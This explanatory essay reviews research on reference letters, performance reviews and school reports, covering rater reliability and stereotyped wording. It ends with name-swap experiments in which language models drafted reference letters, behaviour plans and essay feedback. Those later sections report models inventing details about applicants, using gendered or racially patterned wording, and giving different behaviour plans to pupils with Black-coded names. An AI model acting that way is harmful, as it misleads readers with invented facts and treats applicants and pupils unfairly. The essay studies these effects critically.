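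The economics applications show similar disagreement on a much larger scale. Bai and colleagues found that referees often gave the same applicant very different ratings, even though applicants choose their own referees and presumably pick people who like them. These differences affect applicants' chances of admission. About 21% of applicants got into a top-ten programme. Bai and colleagues estimate that, for an average applicant, a referees' score one standard deviation higher (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average) went with a 32% chance of getting in if the GRE score stayed the same. A GRE score one standard deviation higher went with a 25% chance.

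Referees who wrote at least two letters in the sample distinguished more sharply between applicants than those who wrote only one, and their ratings rose more steeply with applicants' test scores. They could compare one student with another, but they also tended to be better-known researchers, so experience may not be the only reason. A language model can write "among the best students I have taught" about any applicant, but the phrase is informative only if the referee has made that comparison.

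Letter length is a less reliable clue. Applicants with longer letters were more likely to get in, but the same referee didn't systematically write more about students they rated more highly. Bai and colleagues suspect that some of the extra length is padding. Words of general praise were associated with a lower chance of admission once the researchers accounted for other features of the letter, while "standout" words were associated with a higher one.

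Evaluators may agree more when they share knowledge of a person and the job. *Disparities in ratings of internal and external applicants* found that a US school district's ratings of applicants for teaching posts were more reliable for people who had already worked or trained there. The researchers suggest that these applicants' referees knew what the district wanted, though some raters may also have seen the applicants teach. Such agreement doesn't prove that the ratings are accurate, because colleagues can share a mistaken view.

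### Letters from people who barely know the applicant

Astronomers use the term *teaching letter* for a reference from someone who knows the applicant only through fairly impersonal coursework. Its writer is in much the same position as Ella's teacher with the three-item note.

An American Astronomical Society task force surveyed 60 graduate programmes and held detailed conversations with nine departments (AAS, 2025). Almost all the programmes (97%) called letters important or very important, and 82% of those that required letters asked for three. Only 5% required the general GRE. Some departments said dropping tests had put more weight on other parts of the application, such as letters. They also complained of "inflation", meaning ever longer and more glowing letters that are hard to interpret, and several regarded teaching letters as relatively useless.

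Requiring three letters helps create the problem. A student who has worked closely with two researchers must find a third person, often a lecturer from a large course, and that lecturer must fill a page. Levesque, Dressing and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations for the Astronomy Graduate Admissions Process*, propose two letters of 500 words each. They expect this to reduce the number of teaching letters significantly. The society's board let them publish the proposal but hasn't officially endorsed it.

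A group of early-career academics had already suggested a different solution, according to the task force. Applicants would submit samples of their research, along with one or two short statements from advisers. The departments the task force interviewed didn't want extra material to read, though several liked the idea of shorter, more focused letters.

These complaints rest on committees' experience, and the task force didn't compare teaching letters with students' later results. They make sense, though, given how little such a referee has seen. The referee may also hesitate to admit having seen so little. In the economics data, applicants were generally less likely to be admitted when a referee ticked the option for not having enough information to judge. A lecturer who knows this could be tempted to guess, and a chatbot makes it easier to turn the guess into a convincing letter.

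### Performance reviews

Most research on workplace reviews is about managers' numerical ratings. The usual estimate of their reliability is 0.52, meaning that two managers' ratings of the same employees correlate at about that level. For two randomly chosen employees, the managers would agree on who is better about two times in three.

More raters would help. If each rater's errors are independent, the reliability of the average of *k* ratings is

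k × 0.52 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.52)

This gives 0.68 for two managers and 0.81 for four. Most employees have only one manager to review them.

Specialists dispute the 0.52 reliability estimate. *When Correcting for Unreliability of Job Performance Ratings* (Shen, Cucina and colleagues, 2014) defends it against LeBreton, Scherer and James, who argue that it is too low. The dispute matters because researchers use the estimate to adjust other results. Suppose a hiring test correlates at 0.30 with managers' ratings. Dividing by the square root of 0.52 raises this to 0.42, an estimate of how well the test would predict ratings free of error. If the true reliability were 0.80, the adjusted figure would be only 0.34, so using 0.52 would make the test look better than it is.

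Kevin Murphy and Richard DeShon made a more basic objection in *Interrater Correlations Do Not Estimate the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings* (2000), which is that two managers may disagree because they see different parts of someone's work or want different things from it. Treating all their disagreement as error would then make each manager look less reliable than they are.

In *Understanding the Latent Structure of Job Performance Ratings* (2000), Steven Scullen, Michael Mount and Maynard Goff tried to separate the sources of disagreement between raters. They used two sets of data covering 4,492 managers. Two bosses, two colleagues and two subordinates rated each manager, who also rated themselves. The individual rater's tendencies explained 62% of the variation in ratings in one set and 53% in the other. The manager's performance explained 21% and 25%.

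The 62% includes anything peculiar to one rater's view of one person, which can mean things only that rater noticed as well as generosity or dislike. People sometimes conclude from it that a review describes the reviewer more than the employee, which goes a little too far. The ratings were also meant to help managers develop, and people may rate differently when pay depends on the rating.

In *Rater Source Effects Are Alive and Well After All* (2010), Brian Hoffman and colleagues re-examined the question with a different statistical model. They found that a rater's position, such as boss or subordinate, mattered more than earlier work had suggested, and that general performance mattered even less. Their results support asking people at several levels, since a boss and a subordinate see different things, but give no reason to trust a single manager's rating more.

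### School reports

Teachers do better when they judge academic achievement. Anna Südkamp, Johanna Kaiser and Jens Möller pooled 75 studies in *Accuracy of Teachers' Judgments of Students' Academic Achievement* (2012) and found an average correlation of 0.63 between teachers' judgements and pupils' scores on standardised tests. At that level, when a teacher judges one of two pupils to be stronger, that pupil also scores higher on the test about 72% of the time. The correlation was 0.76 when teachers knew which test or standard the researchers would use for comparison, and 0.61 when they didn't.

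Teachers vary a good deal around this average. In a 1989 review of 16 studies, Robert Hoge and Theodore Coladarci found correlations from 0.28 to 0.92. A high correlation can also hide a consistent mistake. A teacher who expects every pupil to score ten marks more than they do will still rank them correctly, but will mislead every family about their child's level.

The comparison with tests covers only part of a school report. It gives the reader some reason to trust Ella's B, but no evidence about whether she is hard-working, kind or growing in confidence, because the tests don't measure effort, conduct or character.

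The closest evidence on conduct comes from research on children's behavioural and emotional problems. Thomas Achenbach, Stephanie McConaughy and Catherine Howell reviewed 119 studies in 1987. Ratings by adults who knew a child in similar roles, such as two parents, had an average correlation of 0.60. For adults in different roles, such as a parent and a teacher, the average was 0.28. The reviewers thought that children behave differently in different places, so two adults who disagree could both be right. When a teacher's report calls a pupil "quiet", readers should therefore take the word to describe the pupil in that teacher's lessons, as the same pupil may be talkative at home.

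### What AI drafting could change

AI drafting could remove some of the noise in these evaluations. Two referees may think equally well of an applicant, but one writes fluently and the other produces four stiff sentences. A language model can bring both letters to a similar standard, which would help applicants whose referees write badly or in a second language. It would also make length almost useless as a clue, though the economics data suggest that readers would lose little information.

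Writing references with a chatbot could remove useful information. A referee who has worked with a student for two years might describe the week the student found an error in the group's data. A referee who barely knows the student would struggle to fill the page, and the committee would take the vague letter as a warning. If both use a chatbot, the second letter may gain plausible details, while the first may lose the unusual detail that showed how well the referee knew the student. Numerical ratings are less vulnerable to this problem as long as the referee still chooses them.

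AI drafting that makes letters more consistent can make them either more or less informative, depending on which differences it removes. Suppose, using invented percentages, that 20% of the variation in readers' impressions comes from applicants' real merit, 50% from referees' habits and writing skill, and 30% from other noise. If these sources are independent, the correlation between impression and merit is √0.20, or about 0.45. If AI drafting halves the variation due to referees and leaves the rest alone, merit accounts for 20/75 of the remaining variation, and the correlation rises to 0.52. If drafting also halves the variation due to merit, that fraction becomes 10/65, and the correlation falls to 0.39.

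We can't tell from the studies of human evaluations which effect is larger. Bai and colleagues measured how letters' length and wording relate to admission, but they only counted types of word, so they couldn't tell whether a well-chosen example gave the committee any information. Their letters also date from before ChatGPT. In a direct test, the same referees would write some letters themselves and draft others with AI, and readers would score both without knowing which was which. Researchers would then need to compare the scores with how the students later performed, since readers might simply prefer the better prose.

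## Stereotyped language in evaluations written by people

If a referee reserves "brilliant" for men and "conscientious" for women, readers may mistake the referee's habit for a difference between the applicants. This is worse than calling every student "exceptional", which tells readers little but treats the students alike. Researchers have looked for stereotyped language since the 1980s, mostly in reference letters for American students, academics and doctors.

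In judging these findings, it helps to ask whether the wording differs between groups, whether it still differs between people with equal achievements, and whether the difference changes what readers decide. Suppose reports at Ella's school call 40% of girls "kind" but only 20% of boys. The wording differs, but if the girls did help their classmates twice as often, the word is accurate and isn't stereotyped language. Even if it is a stereotype, it doesn't affect who gets into the advanced practical group if next year's teachers ignore it when they choose pupils.

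### Close reading and word counts

Researchers either read the letters closely or have a computer count words. The best-known close reading, *Exploring the color of glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003), examined 312 letters for people whom a large American medical school hired between 1992 and 1995. Trix and Psenka looked for *doubt raisers*, phrases that might make a reader hesitate about the applicant. Some are openly negative, such as "a somewhat challenging personality". Others hedge, mention something irrelevant such as going to church, or offer faint praise, such as one referee's confidence that Bill would "become better than average". Another referee called a woman's performance "especially impressive" given the turmoil in her personal life, then described her cancer.

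A word-counting program would score "especially impressive" as praise, but a careful reader can see that it hurts the applicant. Careful readers can also find what they expect to find, however. Madera, Hebl and colleagues (2018), in *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia*, point out that Trix and Psenka coded the letters themselves and knew each applicant's sex. It takes judgement to decide that needing "only a minimum amount of supervision" is a slight, and someone who expects slights against women may notice more of them in women's letters.

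Many later studies use *Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count* (LIWC), a program that compares each word of a text with built-in lists and reports the percentage of words in each category. The 2001 version had 2,300 words and word stems in 74 categories, and researchers can add their own lists. If "kind" is on a list of communal words, LIWC will count it in Ella's comment, but also in "the kind of pupil who interrupts". Madera, Hebl and Martin give a similar example in *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (2009). If a letter mentions that the applicant worked with a conscientious research assistant, "conscientious" is counted as a description of the applicant.

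The word lists can be crude. *A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) prints its lists in full. Its list of *standout* words, such as "superb" and "unmatched", includes anything ending in "est". That picks up "finest" and "brightest", but also "honest", "modest" and "request". Its list of *grindstone* words, which describe effort rather than talent, includes anything beginning with "work", so "she worked in my laboratory" counts as a comment on effort. Its ability list includes "natural", which in letters about chemists may refer to natural products.

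Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023) note in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?* that Madera, Hebl and Martin validated their lists of agentic and communal words, but that nobody had yet validated the lists of standout, grindstone and ability words. If a list miscounts words equally often in letters about women and men, the errors mostly hide real differences rather than create false ones. Researchers now use similar lists to analyze letters written by chatbots, as in *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*.

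### Does the wording differ?

Trix and Psenka found many differences between the 89 letters for women and the 222 for men (the remaining letter was for a couple).

| Feature of the letter | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| At least one doubt raiser | 24% | 12% |
| Lacks a basic element, such as any detail of the applicant's record | 15% | 6% |
| At least one grindstone word | 34% | 23% |
| "Accomplishment" or "achievement" | 3% | 13% |
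| "Compassionate", or relates well to patients and staff | 16% | 4% |
| At least one standout word | 63% | 58% |

The last row doesn't fit the pattern. Trix and Psenka still felt that the men's letters were more glowing, so they counted how often standout words were repeated. Among letters with any standout words, those for men averaged 2.0 such words and those for women 1.5. This may be a real difference, but they looked for it only after the simpler count had failed to show one.

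The gap in doubt raisers had a *p-value* of 0.01, which means that if there were no real difference, about one in 100 such samples would show a gap this large. But this calculation treats every letter as independent, as Madera and colleagues noted in 2018. Each applicant had about three letters, so the 89 letters describe only about 30 women. One woman with an awkward career break might account for three of the roughly 21 letters with doubt raisers.

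In *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation* (2016), Kuheli Dutt and colleagues sorted 1,224 letters for postdoctoral fellowships in geoscience into excellent, good and doubtful, judging each letter as a whole instead of counting words. Women were only half as likely as men to receive an excellent letter, and the referee's sex made no significant difference to this. The letters for women and men were about the same length.

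Schmader and colleagues studied 886 recommendation letters for 235 men and 42 women who applied for chemistry and biochemistry posts at one university. The men's letters contained more standout words, but otherwise the letters were more alike than different. They also report, in a passage quoted on the economist Blattman's website, that the women's letters were just as positive and not significantly more tentative. With only 42 women, they could easily have missed a modest difference.

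Schmader and colleagues reported that letters with more standout words tended to have more ability words and fewer grindstone words. Later writers sometimes make the study's findings sound more damning than they were. *Gender and culture bias in letters of recommendation*, for example, says that the men's letters also had more ability words and fewer grindstone words.

Several studies of reference letters for doctors found little or no stereotyped language. *Modern artificial intelligence and large language models in graduate medical education* (Verghese, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) summarises an analysis by Boolchandani (2023) of 2,094 letters for would-be paediatricians, in which the balance of agentic and communal words didn't differ significantly by the applicant's sex or race. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* found no significant differences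 between men and women in its main analysis of 431 letters for would-be neurologists. When the researchers divided the letters by the referee's rank, full professors used more gendered language about men, but the other ranks showed no such gap overall.

Some positive results are also weaker than they look. Lin, Oh and colleagues (2019), in *Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants*, used LIWC to analyze 1,318 letters for 440 applicants. They concluded from four measures with p-values below 0.05 that letters for men and women differ. But LIWC produces nearly 90 measures, so chance alone would produce about 4.5 such differences on average.

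The four differences were also tiny, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen man's letter would score higher than a randomly chosen woman's on "leisure" words, such as "cook" and "movie", about 53% of the time. Lin and colleagues suggest that women's letters may contain fewer leisure words as a comment on their work ethic, but such a small difference is weak evidence for that.

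Results on race are also inconsistent. *Inequity and College Applications* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2024) reviews studies with opposite findings on grindstone words. Powers and colleagues (2020) found more of these words in letters for students of colour applying for orthopaedic training. But in 4,792 letters to a public university in the American Southeast, teachers used slightly fewer of them to describe Black, Latino and Indigenous pupils.

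Good evidence shows that wording often differs between groups, but the evidence for any particular pattern is much weaker. For example, "hard-working" appeared more often in letters recommending women at one medical school thirty years ago, but that isn't enough to conclude that the word is a slight.

### When achievements are equal

Letters for men and women can differ because the applicants themselves differ. In *Gender Bias in Letters of Recommendation for Cardiothoracic Surgery Applicants*, letters for men averaged 518 words and letters for women 492. But the men also had better exam results, averaging the 61st percentile compared with the 51st for women, so their referees may have had more to praise.

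Madera, Hebl and Martin dealt with this by recording what was on each applicant's CV. They analysed 624 letters for 194 people who applied for eight junior posts in a psychology department between 1998 and 2006. In their statistical model, they controlled for publications, first-author publications, honours, courses taught, years of graduate and postdoctoral work, and the post. They also accounted for each applicant having several letters.

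After these adjustments, referees still used more communal adjectives about women and more agentic adjectives about men. The coefficient was 0.16 in each case, which the researchers call a small effect. Communal adjectives made up 0.69% of the words and agentic ones 0.81%, or three or four words each in a 500-word letter, so one or two words could change a letter's score considerably. A broader measure of agentic language, which included words like "earn", "know" and "insight", showed no overall difference.

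After similar adjustments, Madera and colleagues reported in 2018 that letters for women contained more doubt raisers, whether the referee was a man or a woman. This supports Trix and Psenka's main finding with a better method. But the 2018 paper apparently analyses the same 624 letters for eight junior posts as Madera and colleagues' earlier paper, so those two papers don't provide independent evidence, and both probably describe one department's applicants.

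Publications also don't measure kindness, and Madera, Hebl and Martin acknowledge that the women in their sample may really have been more communal. A referee might also think a man and a woman equally warm but feel more comfortable saying so about the woman. We can't tell from the letters which explanation is right.

Kim and colleagues studied far more letters, over 600,000 that school counsellors sent to colleges through the Common App in 2018–20. All were for pupils who had applied to at least one highly selective college. A program grouped sentences by meaning into topics such as leadership, athletics and intellectual promise, rather than counting words from a list. The researchers checked it against six human coders, whose agreement averaged 0.53 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Adding the program as a seventh coder lowered the average only to 0.52.

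They then compared pupils in increasingly similar circumstances. Letters for pupils whose parents had no four-year degree were on average 2.4 sentences shorter than other pupils' letters, out of about 24. The gap shrank to about half a sentence among pupils with high test scores and the same counsellor. Letters for Black and Latino pupils were shorter than those for White pupils overall, but slightly longer in this closest comparison. Much of the original difference therefore reflected which schools pupils attended and who wrote their letters. Private-school pupils got letters about 20% longer even after the researchers accounted for income and other background differences.

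The results for girls only partly match the stereotype. Counsellors wrote more about girls' personal qualities and less about their academic work and intellectual promise. But they also wrote less about girls' character, the topic that includes words like "kind" and "compassionate", and much more about their leadership, by an amount equal to 50–60% of the average for all pupils. Kim and colleagues didn't account for what pupils did outside class. If more girls run school clubs, that could help explain the difference in leadership, and counsellors would be right to mention it.

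Counsellors wrote less about Asian American pupils' personal qualities in every comparison. Among high scorers with the same counsellor, they also wrote less about these pupils' intellectual promise than about White pupils'. Kim and colleagues suggest that counsellors may credit Asian American pupils' success to hard work instead of curiosity, but add that test coaching could raise scores without a matching change in the classroom.

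Brian Kim's earlier study of teachers' letters for 1.6 million students, summarised in the same paper, similarly found that teachers were about equally positive about most groups but emphasised different topics. Accounting for grades, test scores and activities reduced these differences but did not remove them.

Rhea Steinpreis, Katie Anders and Dawn Ritzke (1999) sent psychologists a CV with either a man's or a woman's name on it, in effect a name-swap test on people. According to *Why so Few, Still?*, the 238 psychologists made four times as many comments raising doubts when the CV had a woman's name. Because the achievements were identical, this is stronger evidence of a double standard than any comparison of real letters, although the psychologists were assessing a stranger rather than describing someone they knew.

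Overall, there is moderate evidence that some differences remain between people with equal records. They are usually smaller than the raw differences.

### Does the wording change decisions?

In the CV experiment, the psychologists' comments didn't always match their decisions. They raised extra doubts about the woman when she was a well-qualified candidate for tenure, but they were just as willing to give tenure to her as to the man. When the candidate was a less experienced job applicant, they preferred to hire the man.

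Madera, Hebl and Martin removed names from their letters, replaced every "he" or "she" with "he/she", and asked six psychology professors to rate how likely they would be to hire each applicant. Letters with more communal language still got lower ratings, with a coefficient of −0.28, while agentic language made no significant difference.

This doesn't prove that the word "kind" puts employers off. A referee with little to say about someone's research may fill the space by describing that person's pleasant manner, and the professors may have marked the letter down for what it left out. Trix and Psenka cite a school reference, quoted by LaCroix in 1985, that describes a girl called Betty as "polite, quiet, gentle, friendly, and cooperative". None of these words is a criticism, but the reader learns nothing from them about her work, a weakness that Ella's comment partly shares.

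The women in the study also didn't get significantly lower ratings than the men. Communal language was linked both to women and to lower ratings, but the combined effect was either too small to produce a significant overall gap or offset by other things in the letters.

Doubt raisers have a clearer effect. The 2018 study by Madera and colleagues included an experiment with 305 university professors, in which some types of doubt raiser lowered evaluations of both male and female applicants. *Why so Few, Still?* reports that a single doubtful sentence in an otherwise positive letter, such as "She is unlikely to become a superstar, but she is very solid", was enough to lower ratings of competence.

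If a phrase harms everyone equally but appears more often in women's letters, women lose more from it overall. Trix and Psenka found doubt raisers in 24% of letters for women and 12% of letters for men. If each applicant had three independent letters, the chance that at least one contained a doubt raiser would be 1 − 0.76³, or 56%, for a woman and 1 − 0.88³, or 32%, for a man. In practice, referees probably have doubts about the same people, which would lower both figures.

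Few studies follow letters to real decisions. Everyone in Trix and Psenka's sample was hired, so their study can't show whether doubt raisers made applicants less likely to get the job. Boolchandani found that paediatric applicants were more likely to get an interview if their letters had a neutral balance of agentic and communal words. This is an association, and it doesn't suggest that agentic language is always an advantage.

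Jesse Rothstein's study of applications to Berkeley (2022) offers the most direct evidence. According to Kim and colleagues, it found that letters for applicants from under-represented groups, including low-income students, were slightly weaker than others'. Yet applicants from these groups whose letters were of average quality were more likely to get in when admissions readers could see the letters. Readers can learn from a letter about a family illness or an evening job that explains a pupil's grades, and this may matter more than weaker praise. Berkeley designed its admissions process to take account of such circumstances, so the result may not hold elsewhere.

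Wording can lower ratings in experiments, and the evidence is fairly good for doubt raisers. There is much less evidence that group differences in wording affect who gets a real job or university place, and the Berkeley study found that letters helped the group that received weaker ones.

### Performance reviews

The same words in a manager's review may help one employee more than another. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Shelley Correll and colleagues, 2020) examines written reviews and ratings at a large American technology company, and distinguishes between how managers *view* behaviour and how they *value* it. Managers criticised women more often than men for being too aggressive, a difference in viewing. Descriptions of an employee taking charge were associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women, a difference in valuing.

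Researchers can detect a difference in viewing by counting words, but to detect a difference in valuing they also need the ratings. Using identical wording in men's and women's reviews wouldn't necessarily help the women if managers kept rewarding "takes charge" only in men. The study covers a single company, and the same manager usually writes the review and chooses the rating. Some managers may choose a rating first and then find words to justify it, in which case the words didn't cause the rating.

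Andrews and colleagues (2021) analysed 3,864 written evaluations of trainee doctors in internal medicine, which are much like performance reviews. Verghese and colleagues report that this study, by contrast, found no significant gender differences in the quantity or quality of the feedback, though female evaluators wrote more.

### Teachers' expectations and praise

Research on pupils deals more with what teachers expect and how they mark than with the wording of school reports. Seth Gershenson, Stephen Holt and Nicholas Papageorge (2016) used a national survey in which two teachers each predicted how far the same American tenth-grader would go in education. Comparing two predictions for the same pupil holds achievement constant. When a Black pupil had one Black teacher and one who wasn't Black, the teacher who wasn't Black was about 30% less likely to expect the pupil to finish a four-year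 degree.

The comparison can't show which teacher was more realistic, but expectations can affect results. In *Teacher Expectations Matter* (2020), Papageorge, Gershenson and Kyung Min Kang estimated that pupils were more likely to complete college if their teachers expected them to. A low prediction may therefore reduce a pupil's chance of completing college.

Low expectations don't always lead to harsh comments. Kent Harber and colleagues (2012) asked 113 White teachers in American public schools to comment on a badly written essay, supposedly by a Black, Latino or White pupil. Teachers gave more praise and less criticism when they thought the writer was Latino. They did the same when they thought the writer was Black, but only if they felt poorly supported by colleagues and school leaders.

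Because the experiment used identical work, it is good evidence that a pupil's ethnicity can change what a teacher writes. It involved one essay by a stranger, however, and a teacher who has known a pupil all year may behave differently. The essay was poor, and a parent who read only the praise given to the Latino pupil wouldn't know that the child needed help with writing. A LIWC analysis of the comments would still make it look as if that pupil had been treated better.

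## Experiments on what models write about people

Most of the evidence about AI-written evaluations comes from name-swap tests, in which researchers give a language model identical notes under different names. Because the notes are identical, both people deserve the same evaluation, which researchers can never be sure of when they compare real letters. Far fewer experiments measure how often the models invent facts.

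### How a name-swap test works

A model's wording varies partly by chance, so one comment for each name can't show whether the name made a difference. Suppose a model writes 100 comments for Ella and 100 for Jack, and "kind" appears in 60 of Ella's and 45 of Jack's. If the name had no effect, a gap this large would turn up in about 3% of such experiments. Some researchers measure the chance variation directly by sending the same request about Ella twice and comparing the two drafts. They then check whether changing the name to Jack makes a bigger difference.

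"Ella" and "Jack" may suggest different ages or social classes as well as different sexes, so a test that uses only this pair can't show whether sex caused a difference in what the model writes. Researchers can avoid this problem by using many names. They can also change the pronouns or add a label such as "The student is female", which gives the model a stronger signal than a name does.

A name-swap test shows that the model treats the names differently, but it doesn't show which draft is more accurate or whether a reader in a hiring or school setting would notice the difference.

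### ChatGPT's early reference letters

The best-known early test is in *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (Wan, Pu and colleagues, 2023), which used models that companies have since replaced. In the first experiment, each prompt gave ChatGPT only a name, sex, age and occupation. ChatGPT described Kelly, a 22-year-old student, as a "well-liked member" of the university community. It called Joseph, also a 22-year-old student, a "natural leader" and credited him with volunteering and joining engineering clubs, though the prompt mentioned neither.

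Across 120 letters of this sort, the odds of an agentic word were 1.18 times as high in men's letters as in women's. The ratio was 0.91 for communal words and exactly 1 for professional words. The differences and the sample are both small, and Wan and colleagues treated the results as preliminary.

Their main experiment gave the model more information. They took biographies from Wikipedia, made a male and a female version of each, and asked for a reference letter based on each version. ChatGPT produced 6,028 usable letters. A program then labelled each sentence as agentic or communal, and the letters about men had a larger share of agentic sentences.

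The difference had a *t-statistic* of 10.47, so it was more than ten times its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference. That rules out chance, but t grows with the number of letters, so a large t doesn't imply a large difference. If half of the letters were for each sex, the published figures give a gap of about 0.27 standard deviations (2 × 10.47 / √6,028), though Wan and colleagues don't report this result themselves. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen man's letter would be more agentic than a randomly chosen woman's about 58% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.26 for Alpaca, a smaller open model they also tested.

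The agency program adds some uncertainty because Wan and colleagues trained it on examples that ChatGPT wrote. Many of the biographies also seem to describe entertainers, since "actor" and "actress" were among the words that best separated the two sets of letters. The gap for school pupils or accountants could be larger or smaller.

### Did the invented sentences contain more bias?

Wan and colleagues also asked whether the bias was worse in the parts of a letter that the model had made up. To find these parts, they tested for *entailment*. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Ella scored 18 out of 20" entails "Ella got more than half marks", but it doesn't entail "Ella enjoys science". A program compared every sentence of each letter with the biography, and the researchers counted a sentence as hallucinated if the biography didn't entail it.

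Wan and colleagues then compared the hallucinated sentences with the full letters and reported a *hallucination bias*. ChatGPT's hallucinated sentences about men were more positive and more formal than the men's full letters, and those about women were less agentic than the women's full letters. The researchers concluded that the models amplify gender bias when they hallucinate.

The published p-values support a weaker conclusion. The researchers tested only whether hallucinated sentences scored higher than the full letters for men and lower for women. In a one-sided test like this, a p-value close to 1 means the difference was in the opposite direction. On agency, the p-value was about three in a trillion for women and 1.00 for men, so hallucinated sentences were less agentic than the full letters for both sexes. They were also more positive and more formal for both. Alpaca's hallucinated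 sentences also differed from the full letters in the same direction for men and women on all three measures.

The hallucinated sentences may contain more general praise than the rest of the letter, whether the letter is about a man or a woman. To show that hallucination adds bias, researchers would need to compare the gap between men and women in those sentences with the gap in the rest of the letters. The examples in the paper sound stereotyped, with "a joy to work with" for a woman and "natural comedic talent" for a man, but the researchers picked them by hand.

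The examples also show that the count can't serve as a fabrication rate, because it includes ordinary praise and the polite formulas that fill most references. No biography can entail that someone is a joy to work with, or that a referee recommends her "without reservation", because these are a colleague's opinions. A referee who had worked with the comedian could honestly sign either statement, but the method counts both as hallucinations.

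### When the wording of the request reverses the result

Kaplan, Palitsky and colleagues (2024), in *What's in a Name?*, ran a more careful test of ChatGPT-3.5. They published their hypotheses in advance, used the 100 most popular American names for each sex over the past century, and had research assistants type each request into a fresh session. The six requests, none longer than 17 words, asked for a letter supporting an application for a research position, an early career award or a "kind colleague" award, each in a short and a longer version. Including 100 extra letters each for "James" and "Mary", the study collected 1,400 letters.

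Kaplan and colleagues compared the letters on 28 measures from LIWC, a word-counting program that researchers also use on human letters, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. In four of the six requests, letters for women contained more communal words, or more words that guides to reference writing advise against, such as "helpful", than letters for men. For the early career award, Abigail's letter praised her "positive attitude, humility, and willingness to help others", while Nicholas's praised his technical skill and his creativity in solving scientific problems.

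Agentic language followed the stereotype only in the short versions of the two award requests, where women's letters contained less of it. Women's letters contained more of it in the longer versions, and the research-position requests showed no difference. Someone who tried only one of these six requests could have accurately reported that, for that request, ChatGPT favoured men, favoured women or treated them alike.

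Letters written from the short request for an early career award generally used less agentic language for women's names than for men's, but Mary's letters used more than James's. A test based on that pair alone would have shown the reverse of the overall pattern.

### A test of ChatGPT-5.0

*Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation*, by Eric Mao and colleagues, is the only one of these studies to test reference letters from a more recent ChatGPT. In October 2025 they gave ChatGPT-5.0 30 pairs of prompts about would-be orthopaedic surgeons. Each pair described a different relationship between applicant and referee, and its two prompts differed only in whether the applicant was Hannah or Eric. Later that month they repeated the experiment with an applicant called Alex, changing only the pronouns.

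Neither agentic nor communal words differed significantly in frequency in either experiment. Agentic words made up 2.15% of Eric's letters and 2.11% of Hannah's, while communal words made up 0.88% and 0.86%. The letters were also about the same length.

Hannah's letters did, however, contain more auxiliary verbs, personal pronouns and words about communication. Mao and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT's letters contain "nuanced and systematic" differences by gender, and suggest that the extra communication words may present women as more sociable and less independent.

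"Systematic" is too strong. They made 30 comparisons, not counting two checks that confirmed the letters used the right gendered words, and didn't adjust for making so many. At a threshold of 0.05, chance alone would produce an average of 1.5 significant differences. If the comparisons were independent, chance would produce three or more about 19% of the time. None of the three would remain significant after the adjustment that Kaplan and colleagues used.

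A systematic difference should also have reappeared when the applicant was called Alex. The table gives the p-values from both experiments.

| Word category | Hannah and Eric | Alex |
|---|---|---|
| Auxiliary verbs | 0.045 | 0.899 |
| Communication | 0.047 | 0.929 |
| Personal pronouns | 0.005 | 0.917 |
| Prosocial words, such as "loyal" | 0.917 | 0.003 |
| Agentic | 0.761 | 0.555 |
| Communal | 0.856 | 0.767 |

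All three differences disappeared, and a new one appeared in a category that had shown none before. Mao and colleagues suggest that a gendered name combined with pronouns is a stronger signal than pronouns alone. That could explain why the first three differences disappeared, but not why a weaker signal would create a new one. The extra pronouns are the most likely to be real, because Kaplan and colleagues found the same difference in four of their six requests. The gap in communication words is less than one word per letter.

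The experiment can't show that the bias has gone, either. With 30 pairs, it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.53 standard deviations or more, roughly twice the agency gap in ChatGPT's 2023 letters. A study comparing two separate sets of letters would need about 215 letters for each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.27 standard deviations.

### What models write about pupils

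Nobody seems to have published a large name-swap test of end-of-year reports. The closest studies look at behaviour plans and essay feedback, which teachers also write with AI.

Common Sense Media audited four AI teacher assistants in 2025. As part of the audit, its researchers asked MagicSchool's and Google's tools for plans to help a pupil who struggled with reading and behaved aggressively. They ran the same prompt 50 times with names that Americans tend to associate with White people and 50 times with names they tend to associate with Black people, half male and half female, according to Chalkbeat's *AI teacher tools display racial bias when generating student behavior plans* (2025).

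For Annie, Google's Gemini recommended calm, consistent responses to aggression and consistent positive reinforcement. For Lakeesha, it recommended "immediate" responses to aggression and positive reinforcement only for "desired behaviors". For Kareem, it recommended defining expectations clearly and teaching replacement behaviours, but gave no advice on reinforcement or how to respond to aggression.

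Robbie Torney, who directs Common Sense Media's AI programmes, told Education Week that the plans for pupils with Black-coded names had individually seemed "pretty good" (Prothero, 2025, *Are AI Teacher Assistants Reliable?*). The pattern emerged only when the researchers compared the whole set for each group, which a teacher who requests one plan for one pupil can't do.

Google and MagicSchool both said they couldn't reproduce the results. The original difference may have been partly chance, or the companies may have tested the tools differently or after an update. A few quoted plans are also not enough to measure the difference. While it investigated, Google nevertheless switched off the Google Classroom shortcut for generating behaviour strategies. MagicSchool said it tells teachers not to enter pupils' names, which would prevent this particular problem if teachers complied.

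Two later studies used real essays, so the model had some evidence about the pupil. Du, Borchers and Cukurova (2025), in *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics*, tested six models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 600 essays by American pupils. In one experiment they swapped gendered words in the essays, turning "he" into "she" or "mother" into "father". In another they left the essays unchanged and told the model the writer's sex. They converted each piece of feedback into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning and measured how far apart the lists were. They also sent some original essays twice to measure how much the feedback varied by chance.

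All six models changed their feedback more when male words became female than when female words became male. When Du and colleagues stated the writer's sex instead, only the GPT and Llama models changed their feedback. The first result is hard to interpret because an essay about a father who cries differs slightly from one about a mother who cries. Measuring how much the feedback differs also can't show which pupil got the better advice. Du and colleagues read the feedback and found that it gave supposed boys more freedom to choose how to revise and gave supposed girls more instructions.

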